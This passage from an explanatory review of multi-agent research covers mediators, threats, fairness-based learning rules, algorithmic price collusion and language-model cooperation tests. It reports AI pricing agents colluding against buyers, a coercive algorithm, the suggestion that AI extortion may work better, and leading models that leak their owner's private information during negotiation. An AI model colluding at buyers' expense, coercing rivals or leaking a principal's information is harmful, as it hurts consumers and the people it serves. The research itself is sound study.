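Both sides must trust the mediator completely, because it controls both decisions. Sun and colleagues argue that a mediator could profit by taking bribes, especially when neither side can prove that the mediator cheated. A mediator that sets prices for competing sellers also concerns buyers, because it is effectively running a cartel. Normann and colleagues cite a case in which the US Department of Justice argued that competing hotels had delegated their pricing to the same algorithm provider.

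A mediator can also intervene earlier, by influencing which agents the principals deploy. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two principals choose models for a contract negotiation, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool shifts bargaining power towards the second principal. In equilibrium both choose cheap models, the second uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second principal is slightly worse off and might prefer a platform without the ban.

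In another example, a mediator changes the outcome without spending anything. Two principals must choose the same communication format for their agents. The first gets 5 and the second gets 3 if both choose ordinary language, the reverse if both choose a structured format, and each gets −2 if they choose differently. The mediator promises the first principal a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and the other doesn't. Language is now the first principal's best choice whatever the second chooses, so the second chooses it too, and the mediator never pays the bonus. But this works only if both principals believe that Madmon and Tennenholtz's mediator would pay, and they may not believe it if the mediator is a platform that profits from one of the formats.

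### The same devices can enforce threats

A device that makes promises binding can often make threats binding too. In the game of chicken, a firm could put a deposit of 2 into a smart contract that destroys the money if the firm ever yields. Yielding to a rival that refuses to yield would then leave the firm with −1 instead of 1, so it would rather refuse as well and get 0. A rival that sees this in time will yield. If both firms make such deposits at the same moment, the better enforcement makes it harder for either to back down, and the deal collapses.

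Leskelä argues that threats will be harder to make credible than promises to cooperate. Verifying a commitment often takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which are better suited to destructive threats than to complicated trades.

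That exception is broad, because anyone can read a public smart contract, and the code still runs if a court refuses to enforce the threat. The argument is weaker still when the target is a learning agent. Brown and MacKay's coercive algorithm works without the rival's help, because the rival's agent learns from its own profits that undercutting doesn't pay. Even if a target can refuse to read a threat, it can't easily stop its agent from learning from the market.

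Some devices favour agreement. Zhu and colleagues' protocol binds nobody unless everyone commits, so no agent can use it to impose a threat on the others. A mediator could also refuse to enforce threats, though it would need to decide what counts as one. The flexible lawyers in the divorce example cooperate with each other partly because each will be aggressive towards anyone else. If a mediator treated that aggression as a threat and refused to enforce it, a spouse could hire a tough lawyer and take advantage of the other spouse's flexible one.

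## Does greater strategic skill lead to cooperation or to competition?

The same commitment devices can enforce both promises and threats, so much depends on how agents and their owners use them. More skilful agents might see that both sides lose by fighting, or they might become better at fighting. The outcome depends on what they are skilled at and whether one or both sides have the skill. It also matters who gains when they cooperate.

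In a game called the *traveller's dilemma*, skill can hurt both players. Each names a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are the same, both players get that amount. If they differ, both get the lower price, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. (These payoffs come from the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for language models.)

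If both players name 5, each gets 5. A player that expects its rival to name 5 does better by naming 4, which earns it 6 and leaves the rival with 2. A player that expects 4 should name 3, and one that expects 3 should name 2. An owner therefore wants an agent that reasons one step further than the rival's agent. If both owners keep improving their agents, both agents end up naming 2 and getting 2.

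Now suppose the agents play repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. Both name 5 until one undercuts, and then both name 2 forever. An agent that undercuts gets 6 once and 2 in every later round, for an average total of 14, while an agent that keeps naming 5 averages 25. Planning ahead therefore supports cooperation here but doesn't guarantee it, because naming 2 in every round is also an equilibrium, and an agent that expects its rival to do so should do the same.

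Skill at influencing a rival's learning can also lead to either cooperation or competition. In Hutter's experiments, it led agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but to fight over who would yield in chicken. If only one side has the skill, that side may exploit the other or raise both sides' profits, as the seller did when it led a no-regret learner to charge more.

### Judging learning rules by their long-run results

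If owners copy whichever agents have earned the most, cooperative agents might spread without anyone setting out to cooperate. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues tested this in simulations in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021). Each player's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Players start with random strategies. At each learning step, a player considers changing one of its probabilities by at most 0.1 and compares the payoffs before and after the change.

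A selfish learner makes the change if its own payoff would rise. The alternative, *fairness-mediated team learning* (FMTL), has two goals. If the players' current payoffs are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, then with probability

$$\omega=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\pi_1-\pi_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

the learner makes the change only if it would raise the total payoff. Otherwise it makes the change only if it would narrow the gap between the payoffs. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. At $\sigma=0.1$, it always pursues the total when the payoffs are equal, but does so only 61 percent of the time when they differ by 0.1 and 1 percent of the time when they differ by 0.3.

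In the main game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. This is the petrol stations' Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Only about 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one learner in each pair used FMTL, most pairs ended up cooperating.

This happened even when both players started by always defecting. Their payoffs are then equal, so the FMTL learner tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. Its fairness goal stops it from cooperating unconditionally while the other player defects. Once the FMTL learner rewards cooperation reliably enough, the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too. Both goals are necessary, because a learner that pursued only the total let its rival exploit it, and one that pursued only fairness got equal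 but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules themselves compete, with the more profitable rule spreading through a population. The result depends on how many learning steps the players take before anyone compares their payoffs:

| Learning steps | Which rule spreads |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever is already common enough |
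| More than about 60 | FMTL |

With a long enough horizon, FMTL took over even when only one player in a thousand used it at first. An owner who expects to keep its agent that long should deploy FMTL whichever of the two rules its rival uses. In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as the FMTL learner it was playing. FMTL spreads anyway because, against a selfish learner, another selfish learner earns less than an FMTL learner would. An owner who compared its profits only with its rival's could therefore abandon FMTL and earn less as a result.

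FMTL also won in the stag hunt and in versions of chicken where the total payoff is highest when both players yield. Selfish learning could survive where taking turns gives a higher total than both yielding, because two selfish learners already reached that higher total, though they often shared it unequally.

FMTL has a different goal from selfish learning, much like the agents whose owners misstate their payoffs, but it is no better at planning. McAvoy and colleagues tested it against a fairly simple opponent, and for each game they generally chose the $\sigma$ that earned the FMTL learner the most against that opponent. They report similar results with one value for all the main games. An opponent designed to exploit FMTL might do better.

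A concern for fairness can also protect a player against extortion. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a Prisoner's Dilemma against one of two computer programs, one extortionate and the other generous. Both programs rewarded extra cooperation equally. Against the generous program, cooperation rose from 31 percent in the first three rounds to 85 percent in the last three. Against the extortionate one, it rose only to 33 percent. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer, so an AI agent that practises extortion might have more success if people know it is an AI.

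### One player who breaks from the rule

Agents that can't see each other's payoffs are easier to exploit. Shah and Marden proved that for any learning algorithm that maximises the total payoff, there is a game in which some player gains by abandoning it. They also show how much skill the deviation takes, using an existing algorithm in which each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its last action. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and tries actions at random until it settles again. It is more likely to settle after a high payoff. If all the agents follow the algorithm, they spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, as long as no group of players is cut off from the rest.

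In the Prisoner's Dilemma from Shah and Marden's proof, two players who use this algorithm cooperate and get 0.5 each. If one player instead always defects, the other learns to defect too and both get 0.2, so this crude deviation leaves the defector worse off.

A player can gain from a subtler deviation, which keeps the algorithm but changes one setting so that the player's agent is harder to satisfy. If this setting is twice as high as the other player's, the algorithm in effect counts the deviant's payoff twice. Mutual cooperation then scores $2(0.5)+0.5=1.5$. The outcome where the deviant defects and the other player cooperates scores $2(0.8)+0=1.6$, so the agents settle on that outcome. The other player can prevent this by making its own agent as hard to satisfy as the algorithm allows. But Shah and Marden construct a different learning rule that still gets the deviant 0.8.

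A single faulty agent can also do damage. If one player acts at random, the others never settle on anything. Shah and Marden prove that no algorithm that uses only a player's own actions and payoffs can avoid such problems in every game. An FMTL learner can also see that its rival is earning more and try to close the gap.

### Owners who choose among pricing agents

Pricing agents usually take a long time to learn to collude, and an owner may not want to wait. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) therefore studies owners who deploy agents already trained with a different partner. Each owner chooses a type of trained agent and how fast it keeps learning. Some types price competitively, some collude but are easy to exploit, and others collude and are hard to exploit. The agents then play for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

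Luo and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from 0 percent, the competitive profit, to 100 percent, the monopoly profit. With Q-learning agents and equal costs of 1, both owners chose exploitable colluders that learned fast in one equilibrium, and collusion reached about 70 percent. In another, the owners randomised over several types, and collusion reached about 50 percent. Collusion was weaker when the agents had less time or started with pessimistic estimates of future profits. It was also weaker when both firms' costs fell to 0.8, because undercutting became more attractive.

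In Luo and colleagues' study, where owners choose their agents' algorithms and settings, collusion disappeared when one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8. The lower-cost firm did better with a competitive agent, and its rival had to protect itself. Calvano and colleagues had found high prices even with a larger difference in costs, but they gave both firms the same algorithm and settings.

The UCB algorithm, which tries prices that look promising or that it knows little about, colluded more than Q-learning when it faced other UCB agents. But against most types of UCB agent, an owner did best by deploying a Q-learner with random starting estimates. So the high prices that UCB agents reach together may not last if owners can choose other algorithms.

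Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with four possible prices and 50 rounds. Without strategic advice or a history of earlier play in its prompt, it mostly charged the competitive price. It behaved very differently when the prompt contained a history of playing a reciprocating opponent. In the two equilibria without randomisation, both agents had such a history and earned close to the monopoly profit. One of these agents could restore high prices after a long period of competition. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its opponent did.

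In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) find much less collusion. In their model, owners deploy untrained Q-learners and choose three settings: the learning rate, how often the agent tries a random price, and how much it values future profits. With ten possible values for each setting, there are 1,000 possible agents and a million pairs. They simulated every pair 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, and took into account the profits that agents lost while experimenting.

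In the only equilibrium, both owners give their agents a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22, and a 28 percent chance of setting a random price. Prices fluctuate and average only slightly above the competitive level. The agents could earn more with other settings, but the owners would have to choose these jointly, which Carissimo and colleagues call *algorithm orchestration*.

With a discount factor of 0.22, a profit two rounds away counts for about 5 percent of a profit now, so independent owners chose agents that barely plan ahead. Luo and colleagues' Q-learners all had a discount factor of 0.95, which owners couldn't change. These agents had also finished their costly experiments before deployment. Either difference could explain why one study found substantial collusion between independent owners and the other didn't, so it's too early to say that collusion requires orchestration.

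### Writing pricing rules in advance

Many online sellers use software that follows simple rules and doesn't learn. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, had 966 people design such rules in pairs. Each rule set a starting price between 2 and 10 and specified how to change it after winning or losing a sale. The rules then competed for 50 periods, and their owners couldn't intervene until the game ended. In each period, the cheaper seller made the only sale. Each pair played five games.

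Every price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium. A high price lasts if both rules keep it after a sale and match the rival after losing one. Since a rule can't treat the last period differently, nobody can plan to undercut at the end. Average prices depended on what the design software offered:

| Help with designing the rule | Average price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| Chatbot | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
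| Warning and chatbot | 4.15 |
| Warning and a menu of three rules | 4.26 |
| Warning and a tit-for-tat rule available in one click | 5.28 |

The chatbot alone made no significant difference. Offering tit for tat as a one-click option raised prices the most, although only 40 percent of the rules in that group were tit for tat. Pairs in this group came closer to playing best replies to each other than pairs in most other groups, so their high prices weren't simply the result of bad play.

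The effect appeared even when only one seller had received help. When Hillenbrand and colleagues matched the first-game rules of sellers who had help against those of people who had none, prices were 0.33 higher for people who had seen only the warning and 0.63 higher for those offered tit for tat.

The researchers also had language models design rules and told them to maximise their own profit. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than unaided people did. The researchers ran two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, both with and without a long chain of reasoning before answering. Prices were highest for GLM-5 with reasoning. Models with reasoning mostly chose rules like tit for tat with a high starting price, while the others undercut more.

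The average price was 3.55 across 75 pairs that covered every combination of models. It was 5.20 in the 15 pairs where both models used reasoning, which leaves an average of about 3.1 for the other 60. This suggests that reasoning raises prices mainly when both models use it, though 15 pairs is a small sample.

### Language models with and without reasoning

Other studies found that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and Shirado, and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models were more likely to free-ride in social dilemmas. In a *public goods game*, one such dilemma, each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone but keeps more by letting the others pay.

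Tewolde and colleagues' own tests complicate this finding. They gave six models four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played each game once without help and then with mechanisms that can support cooperation:

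- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see what their new partner did before. In the fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator act for them.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

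For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed and voted on the terms. The table gives each model's average payoff against all the others, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
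| None | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Reputation | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. The two versions of Gemini also scored about the same with repetition and mediation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that companies now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced. If so, we can no longer learn much about the effect of strategic skill by comparing the two kinds of model.

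GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games without a mechanism, and the other models exploited it. It was also the worst at using repetition, mediation and contracts. It sometimes identified one action as best whatever the other players did, then chose at random anyway to remain unpredictable. Its cooperation in the one-shot games may therefore have come partly from poor play.

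In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation in these games, but reputation worked badly in practice. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, and they did worse when given more history. Even capable models may fail to use information that could help them cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated owners who gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. It rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and to about 1 with mediation and contracts. As in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, competition between owners favoured cooperative agents when cooperating earned more. But owners could choose only among these six models, none of which was built to exploit the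 mechanisms.

Payoffs alone can't explain when skilful models cooperate. If models always chose the strategy with the highest payoff, they would defect in a game played once and reciprocate in a repeated one. This would explain both the free-riding in the 2025 studies and the high prices in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment. But Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning taught models to defect even in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where reciprocating would have earned them more. The number of players may also matter because, as McAvoy and colleagues note, a player in a larger group can punish a free-rider only by withholding cooperation from everyone.

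### Skill, agreeableness and instructions

A language model may also cooperate because its training has made it agreeable. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that leading models often reveal their owner's private information without being asked and concede as soon as the other side resists. Although these habits suit a helpful assistant, they make a model a poor negotiator.

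The researchers trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to negotiate for its owner in six settings, such as buying goods and scheduling meetings. As a buyer, it opened below its target price in 3 percent of negotiations before training and 78 percent after. A single version of the trained model averaged 0.627 across the six settings, compared with 0.613 for GPT-5.2. The larger model's concessions therefore don't show that it lacked the ability to bargain, or that greater ability would lead it to concede more. The scores measure what each agent gets for its own side, so a higher score may mean a worse result for the other side.

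Hua and colleagues also found that predicting an opponent's next move was associated with better results, but inferring its goals was not.

Instructions also make comparisons harder. An agent told to maximise its own points may defect where the same model, told to be helpful, would cooperate. GPT-5-mini set different prices depending on the history and advice in its prompt. The best test of reasoning keeps the model and its goal fixed and only turns reasoning on or off. Hillenbrand and colleagues did this with two models and found higher prices with reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues found little difference between Gemini with and without reasoning, so the general effect of reasoning remains unsettled.

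### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

How much buyers lose when sellers cooperate depends on the market. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' market, buyers always purchase one unit per period, so the price rise from 3.43 to 5.28 transfers 1.85 per unit from buyers to sellers.

Higher prices usually also stop some people from buying. In Carissimo and colleagues' market, production costs nothing and buyers purchase $6-p$ units at price $p$, so the sellers' total profit is $p(6-p)$. The buyers' gain, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, is about $(6-p)^2/2$.

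| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (competitive) | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 (monopoly) | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

When the sellers cooperate, they gain 4 and the buyers lose 8. The higher price therefore increases total welfare if only the two sellers are counted, but reduces it if the buyers are counted too. The welfare functions in learning tit-for-tat and the scores in CoopEval count only the players in the game. If those players were sellers, a mechanism with a perfect score would give them a perfect cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude.

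Outsiders can benefit when agents fail to cooperate. In Fershtman and Judd's model, for example, buyers gain when owners reward their managers for sales. But when two countries cooperate to avoid a war, most people outside the negotiation gain too. Whether greater skill leads to cooperation is therefore a separate question from whether that cooperation is desirable.

The law in many countries forbids sellers to agree on prices but generally lets them keep prices high by responding to each other without an agreement. Carissimo and colleagues propose asking instead whether each owner set its algorithm to maximise its own profit, given the other's algorithm, or whether the owners chose their settings jointly. This test would catch owners who coordinate their settings, but it would clear those in Luo and colleagues' equilibrium, who choose independently and still reach 70 percent of full collusion.

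Regulators could also look at the companies that supply pricing software. A platform that takes a share of each sale gains when its sellers avoid price wars, and Hillenbrand and colleagues show that a warning and a convenient default can be enough to raise prices. The US Department of Justice accused one supplier, RealPage, of building software that applied price increases in full but softened price cuts. A proposed settlement would require the software to treat increases and cuts alike. Hillenbrand and colleagues think this requirement may be too narrow, because the features they tested raised prices without favouring increases over cuts.
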